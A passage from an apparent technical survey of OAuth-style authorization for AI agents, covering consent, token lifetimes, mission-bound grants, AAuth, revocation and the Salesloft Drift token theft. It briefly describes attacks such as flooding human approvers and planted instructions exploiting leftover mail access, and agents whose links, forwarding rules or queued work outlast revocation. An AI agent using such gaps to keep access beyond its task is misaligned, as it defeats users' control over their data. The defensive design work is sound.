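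The phone gave no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own computer, although in principle it would help if an attacker controlled that computer. It also lets Ana answer when she is away from her desk. In tests with a simulated human approver, flooding the approver with requests still worked against ASU 45–60% of the time. The passkey doesn't display what it signs, so Ana has to trust the page that shows her the card.

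Consent screens have a related weakness, because a client that registers itself chooses the name Ana sees. Even after reading accurate, plain descriptions, every group of Yan's participants approved at least 40% of the actions it saw that went beyond the task.

### When the employer consents

If Ana's mail, calendar, files and code belong to her employer, the employer can grant clients access on her behalf. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to their applications. An administrator decides which clients may reach which tool servers, usually based on employees' roles and groups.

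The extension relies on a draft OAuth standard by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, known as ID-JAG. A JWT is a signed package of data that the receiving service can verify. Ana's chat assistant would connect to the file store as follows:

1. Ana signs in to the assistant through her company's identity provider. The assistant receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who she is.
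2. The assistant sends this assertion back to the identity provider and asks for access to the file store.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it issues an ID-JAG, a second signed assertion that is addressed to the file store's authorization server.
4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to that authorization server, which verifies it and issues an ordinary access token.
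5. The assistant calls the file store with the access token.

Ana sees a sign-in page in step 1 but never sees a consent screen. The file store's authorization server accepts the ID-JAG because it already trusts the same identity provider to sign employees in. Atlassian, which supports the method for its own tools, stresses that the authorization server still controls access tokens, so it can make its own check after the identity provider approves.

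If a company's 500 employees each had Ana's setup, they would see 6,000 consent screens in total, which an administrator could replace with twelve policy decisions. South expects central policies to reduce consent fatigue, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, adds that they reduce the use of tools the company doesn't know about. With only twelve decisions to make, an administrator can also investigate each client more carefully than most employees would.

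The extension also improves security. An attacker who registers a client under a familiar name needs Ana to approve it, but under the extension, the identity provider issues nothing to a client the company hasn't approved. This protects her only if the tool server also stops accepting ordinary consent for her work account. Otherwise, the attacker can still send her the usual consent link.

But Ana may never learn that the chat assistant can read her mail. Her work calendar may contain a medical appointment she would rather keep from the assistant, and a policy based on her role cannot account for that. An administrator's mistake also affects 500 people at once. For consumer applications, the Model Context Protocol documentation describes individual consent as ideal because it gives people control over what can use their data.

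The evidence that people ignore prompts also applies less directly here than it may seem. Anthropic's testers were approving commands in the middle of a coding session, some after 50 earlier prompts, whereas Ana sees a consent screen once for each pair. The Android study is a closer comparison. Most people in it ignored the permissions, but a minority read them, and removing the screen takes the choice away from that minority too.

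The extension also leaves most of Ana's prompts in place. It settles which clients may connect to which servers, so of her 12 + 60d prompts, it removes the 12 but not the 60 a day. It works only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all support it, as its Model Context Protocol interest group acknowledges. The OpenID Foundation (2026) has included it in an event that tests whether different companies' products work together.

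To keep some individual choice, a company could use the identity provider to exclude clients it doesn't trust and require each approved client to get Ana's consent before first using a connection. She would see up to twelve screens again, but only for clients that someone at the company had already checked.

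## How long a grant lasts

When Ana gives her coding agent access to the repository until Friday evening, three periods begin at once. The access token lasts for minutes or hours, and the refresh token usually lasts much longer. Ana's permission, on which both tokens depend, should last until Friday evening. If the access token expires, the agent gets another without Ana noticing. If the refresh token or the permission expires, the agent has to send her back to the authorization server.

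Ana cares most about the permission, but OAuth 2.0 did little to limit how long it lasts. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, notes that the original standard has no rules on when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting". Unless the authorization server sets its own limit, a client can keep renewing its access for years after Ana approves it once.

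### Refresh tokens

A refresh token is more useful to a thief than an access token, because the thief can use it to get new access tokens. Ana's coding agent is especially exposed, because a program on her laptop has no secret to distinguish it from a thief who has copied its refresh token. For such clients, OAuth's security guidance, RFC 9700, requires servers either to bind the refresh token to a key or to rotate it, so that each refresh token works only once.

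Rotation can reveal a theft:

1. The coding agent holds refresh token R1, and a thief copies it.
2. The coding agent exchanges R1 for an access token and a new refresh token, R2. The authorization server marks R1 as used.
3. The thief presents R1. An honest client would have switched to R2, so the server suspects that two parties have the same token.
4. The server cancels R2 as well, and Ana has to approve the coding agent again.

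If the thief presents R1 first, the thief receives R2, and the coding agent sets off the alarm when it presents R1 later. The server can't distinguish the thief from the agent, so it has to stop both. A legitimate client can also cause a false alarm if its connection drops before R2 arrives and it tries R1 again.

Rotation detects a theft only if the real client uses its refresh token again. If Ana stopped using the coding agent in October, a thief who copied its last refresh token can keep exchanging it for new ones, and nobody will present an old token. An end date on the permission would stop the thief.

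Some clients work only while the user is present, so they don't need a refresh token. Model Context Protocol leaves the use of refresh tokens to the client and the authorization server. To seek one, a client may request `offline_access`, a scope for access while the user is away, if the authorization server lists that scope. The client must not assume that it will receive a refresh token.

Tool servers should leave `offline_access` out of the scopes they advertise, because no tool needs its clients to hold refresh tokens. If they include it, a client that requests every advertised scope might ask for lasting access, even if it is a chat assistant that Ana uses only at her desk.

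### Telling the client when access ends

Watson's draft adds two numbers to the authorization server's reply when it issues tokens. `refresh_token_timeout` is how long the client may hold the refresh token without exchanging it. `authorization_expires_in` is how long the user's permission has left. In the draft's example, a user grants access for ten days and the server requires an exchange at least every seven. A refresh token issued on day t then lasts

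min(7, 10 − t) days

| Day of issue | Refresh token lasts | Permission has left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 8 days |
| 7 | 3 days | 3 days |

If the client waits eight days before its first exchange, the exchange fails, even though the permission has two days left. The seven-day limit cuts off clients that Ana has abandoned, and the ten-day limit also cuts off a thief who keeps exchanging tokens.

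Neither access tokens nor refresh tokens may outlast the user's permission. A server could issue longer-lived refresh tokens and check both the token's and the permission's expiry dates at every exchange, but Watson considers this a dangerous source of bugs. One missed check would give a client access after the permission had ended.

A single grant can also contain permissions with different end dates. Ana might let a client identify her indefinitely but read her calendar for only a week. The draft recommends that the server report the earliest end date, so the client may ask her to renew some permissions too soon.

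Watson suggests that services have been reluctant to offer time limits because they fear interrupting users. Clients that work in the background, such as travel apps that read a calendar or inbox, are disrupted most when access runs out. If a client has the end date, it can ask Ana to renew the grant while she is at her desk. The server can also let her extend it on a settings page.

The draft doesn't require servers to set a limit. A server without a limit can omit the numbers or return a very large value, such as ten years. The draft also gives the client no way to request a shorter grant, even if it's a scheduler that needs access for only a week. The OAuth working group has adopted Watson's draft and aims to publish it as an informational document.

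### The limits of an end date

Suppose Ana asks her chat assistant to book a hotel in Lisbon, get written confirmation and put the stay in her calendar. The task takes ten minutes if the hotel answers at once, but it may take three days if the manager is away.

When Ana approves access, she doesn't know whether the hotel will reply in ten minutes or on the third day. If she grants access for an hour, the assistant can't read a later reply. If she grants three days and the hotel replies in ten minutes, the assistant keeps its access to her mail for another 71 hours and 50 minutes with nothing left to do. Yu and colleagues' email experiment showed how a planted instruction can exploit a leftover permission like this.

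An end date also doesn't limit the permission to the hotel. During those three days, the assistant could use the same access to write to a customer. A blog post, *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction*, argues that OAuth represents credentials and delegation but not the lasting task they serve. Two drafts from 2026 propose a record of that task, which both call a mission.

### Mission-Bound Authorization

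McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, puts the mission in the authorization server. The Lisbon booking would work like this:

1. The assistant submits a mission intent. This must include the goal in plain language, the tool servers involved and an end date. The assistant sends it directly to the authorization server, because someone could alter it on its way through a browser.
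2. The authorization server works out which permissions the task needs and lists them in the format of Rich Authorization Requests. McGuinness calls this list the authority set.
3. Ana reviews the authority set and approves it.
4. The server computes one hash of the intent and another of the authority set, and records the mission as active.
5. The assistant obtains tokens that carry some or all of the approved authority. The server issues them only while the mission is active.

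The authority set might look like this, with action names made up for the example:

```
[
  { "type": "mission_resource_access",
    "resource": "https://mail.example",
    "actions": ["messages.read"] },
  { "type": "mission_resource_access",
    "resource": "https://mail.example",
    "actions": ["messages.send"],
    "constraints": { "recipient_domain": "hotel.example" } },
  { "type": "mission_resource_access",
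    "resource": "https://calendar.example",
    "actions": ["events.create"] }
]
```

The intent grants nothing by itself. The client wrote it, perhaps with a language model, so the server has to treat it as untrusted. The server then applies its own policy, so two servers may turn the same words into different permissions. "Book a hotel" could produce a list that includes Ana's whole file store. The draft therefore requires the approval screen to show the authority set, not just the goal.

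McGuinness prefers the client to propose a list of exact permissions in its intent. The server can narrow this list but not widen it. Given the same proposal and policy version, the server must derive the same final list every time, so an auditor can repeat the step. A server may instead derive the list from free text, but it should disclose that the result can vary.

The server computes both hashes with the same formula:

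h = SHA-256(canonical(typ, iss, value))

Here `value` is the intent or the authority set, `typ` identifies which, and `iss` identifies the authorization server. "Canonical" means the server first writes the data in a fixed form, so the same content always produces the same hash. If someone later adds the file store to the recorded authority set, the hash no longer matches. Every access token carries the authority hash, so an auditor with the full list can link each token to what Ana approved.

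The hashes don't show whether the permissions suited the task or whether the screen described them well. The intent hash is also weaker evidence than the authority hash because the draft doesn't put it in tokens. Someone who controlled the authorization server could replace both the intent and its hash, and checking the tokens wouldn't reveal the change.

Tokens can narrow the approved authority but never widen it. If the hotel asks for a copy of Ana's passport and the assistant needs access to her file store, the assistant must get a new approval. A tool server that supports missions must refuse a request if it can't enforce one of the constraints. An older mail server that checks only scopes would ignore the constraint on recipients, so the assistant could write to anyone.

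A mission is active, revoked or expired, and once revoked or expired, it can't become active again. While the mission is active, the assistant can wait three days for the hotel to reply, then get a new access token and finish the booking. Access tokens in McGuinness's examples last five minutes, so any token still valid when the mission ended would soon expire. Every client's refresh token must be rotated or bound to a key, even if the client can store a secret securely.

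The intent can also cap the number of times the server issues tokens. This suits a task with a long wait, because the assistant's idle time doesn't count toward the cap. With five-minute tokens, a cap of six would allow about half an hour of access, spread over as many days as the hotel needs.

The draft handles the ten-minute case less well because it has no "completed" state. The client may list success criteria, such as "hotel confirmed", but only for people to read, and the server must not use them to control authority. If the hotel confirms at once, the mission still runs until its end date unless a person or another program notices that the task is over and revokes it. An optional companion draft adds ways to suspend and complete a mission.

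The authorization server also does not evaluate each action. McGuinness considers the basic draft sufficient for low-risk work with narrow authority and short-lived tokens, but calls for a separate check at run time when an agent's actions have serious consequences. Without that check, a planted instruction can still lead the agent to misuse anything in the authority set.

### AAuth

Hardt (2026), who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, proposes a new protocol in *AAuth Protocol*. AAuth starts with the agent's identity. Each running agent has its own signing key and an identifier of the form `aauth:name@domain`, and a server called the agent provider certifies that the key belongs to the identifier. Two copies of Ana's coding agent would therefore have different identifiers. The agent signs every request with its key and doesn't have to register before it contacts a new tool server.

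In OAuth, the tool server determines which authorization server Ana must use. In AAuth, she chooses a person server, which represents her to every tool. It manages her consent and her missions, and keeps a log. If her chat assistant wants to use the calendar, the usual exchange is:

1. The assistant gets a token from the person server that identifies Ana but carries no permission. It presents this token to the calendar and asks for access.
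2. The calendar returns a signed description of the access required.
3. The assistant takes the description to the person server, which compares it with the mission and the log, asks Ana if necessary, and issues an auth token.
4. The assistant calls the calendar with the auth token.

AAuth has four other modes. In the simplest, the tool server decides using only the agent's identity. In the most complex, the tool has its own policy server, which issues the auth token after the person server contacts it.

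There is no refresh token to protect by rotation, but each renewal involves two servers instead of one. When an auth token expires, the assistant requests a new description from the calendar and takes it to the person server, so the calendar can reduce or refuse access each time. An auth token can't outlive the token used to obtain it. If that token has thirty seconds left, the new auth token lasts thirty seconds at most, and Hardt advises agents to renew their own tokens when fewer than five minutes remain.

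A mission in AAuth is a description in ordinary language. Hardt's example is a trip to Japan for two adults on a budget of about $5,000, with an itinerary for approval before any booking. The agent requests tools to search the web, book flights and book hotels. The approved mission lists only tools for searching and reading, so the agent has to ask before it uses a booking tool. The person server identifies the mission by a hash of the approved version, and later tokens carry that hash. If a hotel is full, the agent proposes an update. The person server adds accepted updates to the log and leaves the original text unchanged.

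These lists restrict the agent less than an authority set does. The protocol doesn't enforce the list of tools, and the agent can access services that the mission doesn't mention if the person server agrees. The main limit is the judgement of whoever compares each request with the mission, which may be Ana or software acting for her. That judgement relies partly on the agent's reports of what it has done, which could be wrong if the agent has been misled.

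Hardt defends this choice by arguing that no policy engine can determine whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. He is right that a scope can't determine this, although a spending cap would catch that particular flight. Leaving the decision to judgement also brings back the weaknesses of approval prompts.

A mission is either active or terminated, and a terminated mission never resumes. The person server records why it ended, for example because the task was complete or a newer mission replaced it. Hardt leaves out a suspended state because the person server has no way to notify the agent that a mission has resumed, so the agent would have to keep asking. Ana's mission would stay active while the hotel took three days to reply.

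When the assistant finishes, it proposes completion with a summary of what it did, and the mission ends when Ana accepts. This handles the ten-minute booking better than McGuinness's basic draft, as long as Ana answers. If she ignores the proposal, the mission continues until its end date. AAuth makes that date optional, so a mission without one could stay open indefinitely.

### Whether to extend OAuth or replace it

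Some specialists think agents need neither design. The agent-identity draft on which McGuinness builds applies existing standards instead of defining a new protocol, and treats the agent as an ordinary OAuth client. That is enough for many of Ana's tasks. If she expects the hotel to answer at once, a ten-minute access token with no refresh token ends the agent's authority on time. McGuinness agrees that OAuth needs no change when the credential lasts as long as the task. But a three-day wait raises the problems of how to turn a task into permissions and how to tie later tokens to that task, and the agent-identity draft deliberately leaves both out.

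Another objection is that Rich Authorization Requests already do the job. *Mission Bound OAuth Profile*, which describes the same design as McGuinness's draft, calls this the most natural objection and replies that such requests carry authority but not a task. The reply is fair, though a service could add a task number and an end date to its own requests. Even then, Ana couldn't end her assistant's access to both the mail and the calendar at once when the booking was done. A mission lets her do this if the same authorization server covers both tools. If it doesn't, the second server has to honour the first server's mission, and a companion draft defines this for only one step from server to server.

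Hardt criticises structured requests for a different reason. He argues that agreeing on their fields is feasible for one service but unmanageable across thousands. This criticism also applies to McGuinness's authority sets. His draft defines five shared constraints, including one for amounts of money and one for recipients, but lets each tool server name its own actions.

Hardt's case for replacing OAuth rests partly on experience with MCP. He objects that clients get a different ID at every server, that anyone can use a stolen token, and that no record of the task exists. Metadata documents now largely solve the first problem and key-bound tokens would solve the second, but the missing task record is still a problem.

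Replacement would also take a lot of work for tool servers, many of which haven't even adopted OAuth. Hardt tries to reduce this burden by letting each party adopt AAuth separately. For example, even before any tool server supported the protocol, an agent could ask the person server for permission to write a local file.

Mission-Bound Authorization's own author has argued that the authorization server may be the wrong place to keep missions. The server would have to store approvals and track tasks as well as issue tokens, so agents' work would stall whenever it was slow. An intruder in the server could rewrite the record of what users had approved. The staff who run it also rarely know when a piece of work is finished. He points out that missions would still make sense without OAuth, and that systems that don't use OAuth tokens, such as job queues, may need to check them too.

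He suggests a separate mission service that authorization servers consult before they issue tokens. This would add another service that could fail, and it would still have to turn a request such as "schedule a meeting with the engineering team" into the right permissions. AAuth's person server is already similar, because it holds the mission outside any tool's authorization server. The two authors are therefore closer on this point than the choice between extending and replacing OAuth suggests.

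Both mission drafts are individual submissions, which the IETF has not endorsed. McGuinness's first version dates from 6 July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027. AAuth went from version 5 in mid-June to version 11 on 25 September, so its details may well change again before version 11 expires in March. Only AAuth's draft has a section on implementations.

In June, the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page listed nine active working-group drafts, including Watson's, and 46 related documents, including AAuth. At least ten of the related documents mentioned agents in their titles. The IETF's (2026) materials for the group's July meeting include slides on use cases and gaps in agent authorization, so the group still seems to be working out what agents need. Until tool servers support some form of mission, Ana has to end a grant herself when the task is over.

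## How a grant is revoked

On Tuesday Ana decides to stop using her coding agent and keep her scheduler and chat assistant. Four of her twelve client-tool pairs involve the coding agent, so she has to end four grants, possibly at four authorization servers. Ending a grant stops the agent from getting new tokens, but the access token it already has may still work. Ending the grant also doesn't stop work the agent has already handed to someone else.

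### Ending the grant

OAuth gained a standard method in 2013, when Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, defined the revocation endpoint. This is an address at the authorization server where a client sends a token it no longer needs. The standard is also known as RFC 7009, and it works like this:

1. The coding agent sends its refresh token to the endpoint.
2. The authorization server checks that it issued the token to this client. The scheduler can't revoke the coding agent's tokens, or the other way round.
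3. The server invalidates the refresh token. If it can revoke access tokens, it should also invalidate those from the same grant, and it may end the grant itself.
4. The server replies with status 200, even if the token was already invalid. If it replies with status 503 instead, the client must assume that the token still works.

The client makes this call, so the method suits an honest program that Ana logs out of or uninstalls. It doesn't help if the program has crashed or an attacker controls it. In those cases, she needs the authorization server's own settings page, if it has one. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention that a server might show users a list of their grants, but they don't define the page, so Ana may have to find four different pages.

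*Grant Management for OAuth 2.0*, a draft from the OpenID Foundation, gives each grant an identifier. A client can use it to look up what the grant covers, replace its permissions with a smaller set, or delete the grant. Revoking by identifier is risky unless the caller is authenticated. *NEBULA* (2026), a specification for refresh tokens, reports that one of its earlier revisions mistakenly let a caller revoke a session with only the token's lookup key. That key can appear in logs, so anyone who read them could have logged out any user. The current revision requires clients to present the whole token. Administrators can still revoke by identifier, but only after the application has authenticated them.

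Other proposals would revoke several tokens at once. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) lets a security tool or identity provider ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. That suits a hijacked account, but it would stop all three of Ana's clients. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) is closer to what Ana wants. Chen and Su object that RFC 7009 handles one token at a time, and they propose requests that cover a whole agent and whatever depends on it. Their proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed.

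### How revocation reaches the tool server

After the authorization server ends the grant, the repository still has to stop accepting the coding agent's access token. How soon it does depends on the kind of token.

Some access tokens are handles, random strings that point to a record at the authorization server. The repository can't interpret a handle, so it uses a process called introspection, in which it sends the token to the authorization server and gets back a reply with an `active` field. After Ana ends the grant, the field is false and the next call fails. *Capability-Based Multi-Tenant Access Management in Crowdsourced Drone Services* (2025) points out two drawbacks: the tool server needs a separate query for each token, and the authorization server can see which tokens are in use and where. A tool server can reduce the traffic by reusing each reply for a minute, but revocation may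 then take up to a minute to take effect.

Other tokens are self-contained. They include the permissions, the expiry time and a signature, which the repository checks without contacting anyone. *FirecREST v2* (2025) describes an interface to supercomputers that uses such tokens. Its developers accept that they can't revoke a token after issuing it and that changing a user's role doesn't affect tokens already issued, so they rely on very short lifetimes. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation extremely hard or even impossible when all checking is offline, and consider an online check worth the delay in most cases.

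*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a status list as a row of bits with one entry per token. When the authorization server issues a token, it includes the position of that token's entry. To revoke the token, the server changes the entry from 0 (valid) to 1 (invalid) and publishes the list again. If each entry has two bits, the server can also mark a token as suspended, so Ana could pause her coding agent while she investigated something it had done. At one bit per entry, a list for a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. The repository downloads the whole list, so the authorization server can't tell which token the repository is checking. In November 2026 the specification was with the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication as a standard.

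With a status list, a revoked token keeps working until the repository fetches a newer copy of the list. The authorization server could instead notify the repository directly. Lodderstedt and colleagues noted in 2013 that no standard existed for such a message, but the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework now provides one. The authorization server sends a signed event, such as a notice that a session has ended, and the response is left to the tool server. Revocation can then take effect within seconds, without a query for every call. Both servers have to support the framework, and the event has to identify the client. If it identifies only Ana, the repository may cut off all three of her clients.

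### How many calls still succeed

Suppose the coding agent makes r calls a minute with a self-contained token that lasts L minutes, and the repository checks only the signature and the expiry time. If Ana ends the grant at a random moment in the token's life, the token has L/2 minutes left on average. The number of calls that still succeed is

average = rL/2

worst case = rL

At ten calls a minute, a client with a 60-minute token can make 300 more calls on average after its grant is revoked, and 600 at worst. With a five-minute token, it can make 25 on average and 50 at worst.

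The average applies only if the client waits for its access token to expire before renewing it. A thief with the refresh token can renew as often as the server allows, so the thief's access token is always nearly new and the exposure stays close to the worst case.

The worst case can also be slightly worse than rL. A large authorization server runs on many machines, and some may issue new tokens before they have a record of the revocation. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, allow for this with a budget of

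v(TTL + δ)

operations, where v is the rate of calls, TTL is the lifetime and δ is the time the revocation takes to spread. If that takes two minutes, the agent can pick up a fresh 60-minute token just before the last machine is updated, and the limit rises from 600 calls to 620.

Shorter-lived tokens have to be renewed more often. Ana's twelve pairs need 12 refreshes an hour with 60-minute tokens and 144 with five-minute ones. The table compares these with the other methods, assuming every pair makes ten calls a minute.

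| Method | Calls after revocation, average | Worst case | Hourly traffic for Ana's twelve pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens, no other check | 300 | 600 | 12 refreshes |
| Five-minute tokens, no other check | 25 | 50 | 144 refreshes |
| 60-minute tokens, status list fetched every five minutes | About 25 | 50 | 12 refreshes and 48 list downloads |
| 60-minute tokens, introspection on every call | 0 | 0 | 12 refreshes and 7,200 queries |

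One person's 144 refreshes an hour are a negligible load, but a company with 500 employees like Ana would generate 72,000 an hour, or 20 a second. Short-lived tokens also make every client dependent on the authorization server. If it goes down, all of Ana's clients stop within five minutes, whereas 60-minute tokens would keep most of them working through a short outage.

The 48 list downloads come from four tool servers that each fetch one list twelve times an hour. This number doesn't grow with the number of users, because the same list covers everyone's tokens. A busy service can therefore use a status list to get the same exposure as a five-minute token with far fewer requests, as long as the authorization server publishes each change promptly.

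Fifty calls may still be too many, because an agent needs only one to delete a branch or send a file to a stranger. For the most damaging actions, the repository should check with the authorization server every time, even if it accepts a short delay in revocation for reads.

### Revocable forwarders and credential gateways

Each of these methods leaves a real credential with the client and then tries to stop it from working. Capability systems avoid the problem by never giving the client the real thing. The owner hands out a revocable forwarder, which needs only a few lines of code:

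```
make_revocable(resource):
    enabled = true

    forward(request):
        if enabled: return resource(request)
        else: refuse

    revoke():
        enabled = false

    return forward, revoke
```

Ana gives `forward` to the coding agent and keeps `revoke` for herself. When she calls `revoke`, the agent's next request fails. The next request from any helper the agent passed the forwarder to also fails, because the helper and the agent share a switch. Her other clients have their own forwarders and keep working.

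The forwarder must also wrap every reference it returns in the same kind of forwarder. Otherwise, an agent that asks for a folder could get direct references to the files inside, and those would keep working after the forwarder is disabled. Capability researchers call a forwarder that consistently wraps what it returns a membrane.

A credential gateway applies the same idea to OAuth:

1. The gateway gets a token for Ana's repository through the usual OAuth flow and keeps it.
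2. It gives the coding agent a different credential, which works only at the gateway.
3. When the agent makes a call, the gateway checks that Ana still allows this client, then makes the call to the repository with the real token.
4. Ana removes the agent from the gateway. Its next call fails, even if the repository token has 59 minutes left.

MiniScope holds users' credentials and forwards permitted calls. Zhou and Zhang report that it cancels an agent's session tokens when the user withdraws the authorization behind them. They also describe SUDP, in which the user approves one precisely described operation and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only that operation, which leaves no standing permission to revoke.

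Many password vaults don't offer immediate revocation. If a vault gives the coding agent the real key, the agent can keep a copy that still works after Ana removes the agent's access to the vault. Ana can revoke access immediately only if the vault uses the key on the agent's behalf.

Gateways are most useful where tools still accept only static keys, because they let Ana cut off one client without replacing a key that the others share.

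However, the gateway has to be the only route. If the coding agent also has an old repository key saved on Ana's laptop, it can bypass the gateway. The gateway also needs a separate grant from the repository for each client. Otherwise, the repository's settings page would show all three clients as one. An intruder who takes over the gateway gets every credential it holds.

### When the client has passed authority on

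By Tuesday, the coding agent may have given some of its authority to helpers or other services. Revoking the agent's grant has to end that authority too, without stopping anything Ana's other clients still need.

In AAuth, Hardt's proposed alternative to OAuth, each server can revoke only the tokens it issued. If Ana ends the coding agent's mission, her person server refuses all further requests under it and should revoke the tokens it already issued by notifying each tool server. If a tool has its own policy server, the person server notifies the policy server instead, which revokes the tokens it issued for the tool. The person server also records which earlier token each later one came from, so it can trace the tokens issued along a chain of services and should revoke those too.

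A server that receives a revocation records it, then notifies the servers further down, and doesn't report that it has finished until each notification has a result. That result can be a failure, since the server below may have no revocation endpoint or may not respond. The person server may show Ana the result for each tool, so she could see that her calendar had confirmed the revocation and her repository hadn't. RFC 7009 has no equivalent, because its reply covers only the authorization server.

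If a notification doesn't get through, access ends only when the token expires. Hardt limits tokens for ordinary access to one hour, so at ten calls a minute the coding agent could make up to 600 more calls. Some tools accept an agent's own identity token directly, and nobody can revoke that token there. It should last no more than 24 hours, which still allows 14,400 calls at the same rate. Hardt advises anyone who needs immediate termination to use shorter-lived tokens rather than rely on notifying every server.

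The company that certifies the agent's identity can also start a revocation, for example after a break-in. The person server then revokes everything it issued to that agent. But the agent stays linked to Ana, and a new identity token from the same company will be valid, so this won't block the agent permanently.

Shared helpers complicate matters further. Suppose Ana's clients have delegated as follows:

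- The coding agent uses a test runner.
- The coding agent uses a file helper.
- The chat assistant uses the same file helper.

If a system cuts off the coding agent and everything below it, the chat assistant loses a helper it still needs. Under the rule Liu and colleagues propose in VERA, an agent keeps its access while at least one unrevoked path leads to it from the user. If G is the graph of delegations and e is the one that Ana withdraws, the agents that lose access are

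reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where reach gives the agents that some path connects to her. In this case those are the coding agent and the test runner. Each delegation carries a signature, so a tool server can check the result from signed records without asking a central service.

Liu and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones on 25 combinations of workflow and input, each run 20 times in LangGraph. In all 320 tests where a shared agent still had another valid path after a withdrawal, VERA kept the agent working, while a rule that cuts off everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it. Another rule, which follows delegations only within one organisation's systems, missed all 880 cases in which the loss of access should have extended to another organisation.

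These results follow from the definitions, so the repeated runs add little. How often agents are shared in practice matters more. The same researchers extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 open-source applications, and 31 of the graphs had at least one component with more than one parent. Sharing therefore seems common, though a graph of a program's steps is only a rough guide to who has delegated what.

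Withdrawals made at the same time also have to be evaluated together. Suppose the file helper has access only through the coding agent and the chat assistant, and Ana cuts off both at once. If the software checks each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the helper still has a path through the other client, so it leaves the helper running even though both paths are gone. In random graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of such cases.

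### Why a surviving helper must lose some access

VERA's rule determines whether the file helper stays active, but not what it may still do. Suppose the coding agent had let the helper read and write files, while the chat assistant had let it only read them. If the helper stays active with its permissions unchanged, it can keep writing files under authority that Ana has withdrawn.

Its permissions should depend on the paths that remain. A path can carry only what every delegation along it allows, and the helper may use whatever at least one path carries:

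permissions = ⋃ (over remaining paths) ⋂ (over delegations in the path) scope

Before Tuesday this gives {read, write} ∪ {read} = {read, write}. Afterwards only {read} is left.

In simple cases, a system could get this result by applying VERA's rule separately to each permission, because every signed delegation names a resource and an action. The helper would then still be reachable for reading but no longer for writing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that path-dependent authority needs a different rule.

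In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) address the same danger, that authority from a withdrawn grant stays in use because a valid grant hides it. They compare this to laundering. In their design, each ongoing task records which grants it relies on. When Ana withdraws one, the task may continue only if it switches, in one indivisible step, to grants that are sufficient without it. The file helper could finish a search for the chat assistant this way but would have to abandon a half-finished edit.

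AAuth could produce a similar result without a special rule. If the helper had obtained one token through the coding agent and another through the chat assistant, the person server would revoke only the one from the coding agent. This works as long as the helper uses each token only for the client it came from.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, Salesloft's chat agent, answers visitors on companies' websites and held OAuth tokens for many of those companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from these accounts from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, potentially affecting more than 700 organisations. On 20 August, twelve days after the first known intrusion, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

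Most of those twelve days were spent discovering the theft and responding to it, so shorter access tokens would have made little difference. Cutting the token lifetime from 60 minutes to five saves at most 55 minutes once somebody decides to revoke. Until then, a thief with a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, whatever their lifetime.

The first round of revocation also missed some tokens. On 28 August Google warned that the theft went beyond Salesforce. On 9 August attackers had used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts, and Google revoked those tokens as well. Ana could make the same mistake if she revoked the coding agent's access to her repository but forgot that it could also read her mail.

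Revocation couldn't recover the copied data, which contained other credentials. The attackers searched it for passwords, Amazon Web Services keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Revoking Drift's tokens didn't disable these, so each customer had to find and replace its own. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the data taken from its account and replaced them all.

### What survives revocation

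Ana's coding agent may likewise have copies of her data. Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation blocks future reads, but information the agent has already stored needs separate controls on its use and sharing. A copy of the repository on Ana's laptop is easy to delete. She has less control over text the agent sent to its model provider, and none over a file it emailed to someone.

The agent may also have created access that doesn't depend on its token. With permission to share files, it could have made a link that lets anyone who has it open a folder. With permission to change the repository's settings, it could have set the repository to send every new change to an outside address. Both continue to work after Tuesday unless the tool recorded which grant they came from and cancels them when that grant is revoked.

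Queued work can still run after a grant is revoked, and it is the hardest remaining activity to notice. Suppose that on Monday the coding agent asks the mail server to send a customer a progress report on Wednesday morning. Ana then stops the agent, its process exits, and the authorization server revokes its tokens. The mail server still sends the report on Wednesday because it accepted the request while the token was valid.

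Zhu and Wang argue that a system should check authority again at the point where the effect occurs. In their design, withdrawing a grant first prevents anyone from issuing new authority under it. Each service then sets up a barrier, which they call a fence. From then on, the service refuses anything that relies on the old grant, including work already in its queue. The mail server would discard Wednesday's report unless another of Ana's current grants allowed it.

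In tests with simulated late actions, the action went through in all three runs that lacked a fence (two that only cancelled the task and one that only withdrew the grant). It failed in the four runs that included the fence, even after a restart or when an old process tried again. The tests used no real services, so they show that the logic works but not that mail or calendar providers would adopt it. The design also can't certify a service that offers no way to query its queue, block old requests or confirm what it has done. In that case the outcome is "indeterminate", and waiting does not change it to a success.

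*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, includes a procedure for work that can't be stopped in time. The system halts new work, cancels or contains current actions depending on the kind of effect they have, and reports any helpers it can't reach. It then records how long the revocation took, which actions finished before they could be stopped, and what exposure remains. If the revocation takes longer than a preset limit, a person must handle it as an incident.

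Some actions will have an unknown outcome. If the coding agent asked the mail server to send a message just before Ana cut it off, and the connection dropped before the reply, revocation stops the agent from trying again but doesn't reveal whether the first attempt worked. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and the authority behind it until the service confirms what happened. Until then, Ana has to assume the customer may have the message.

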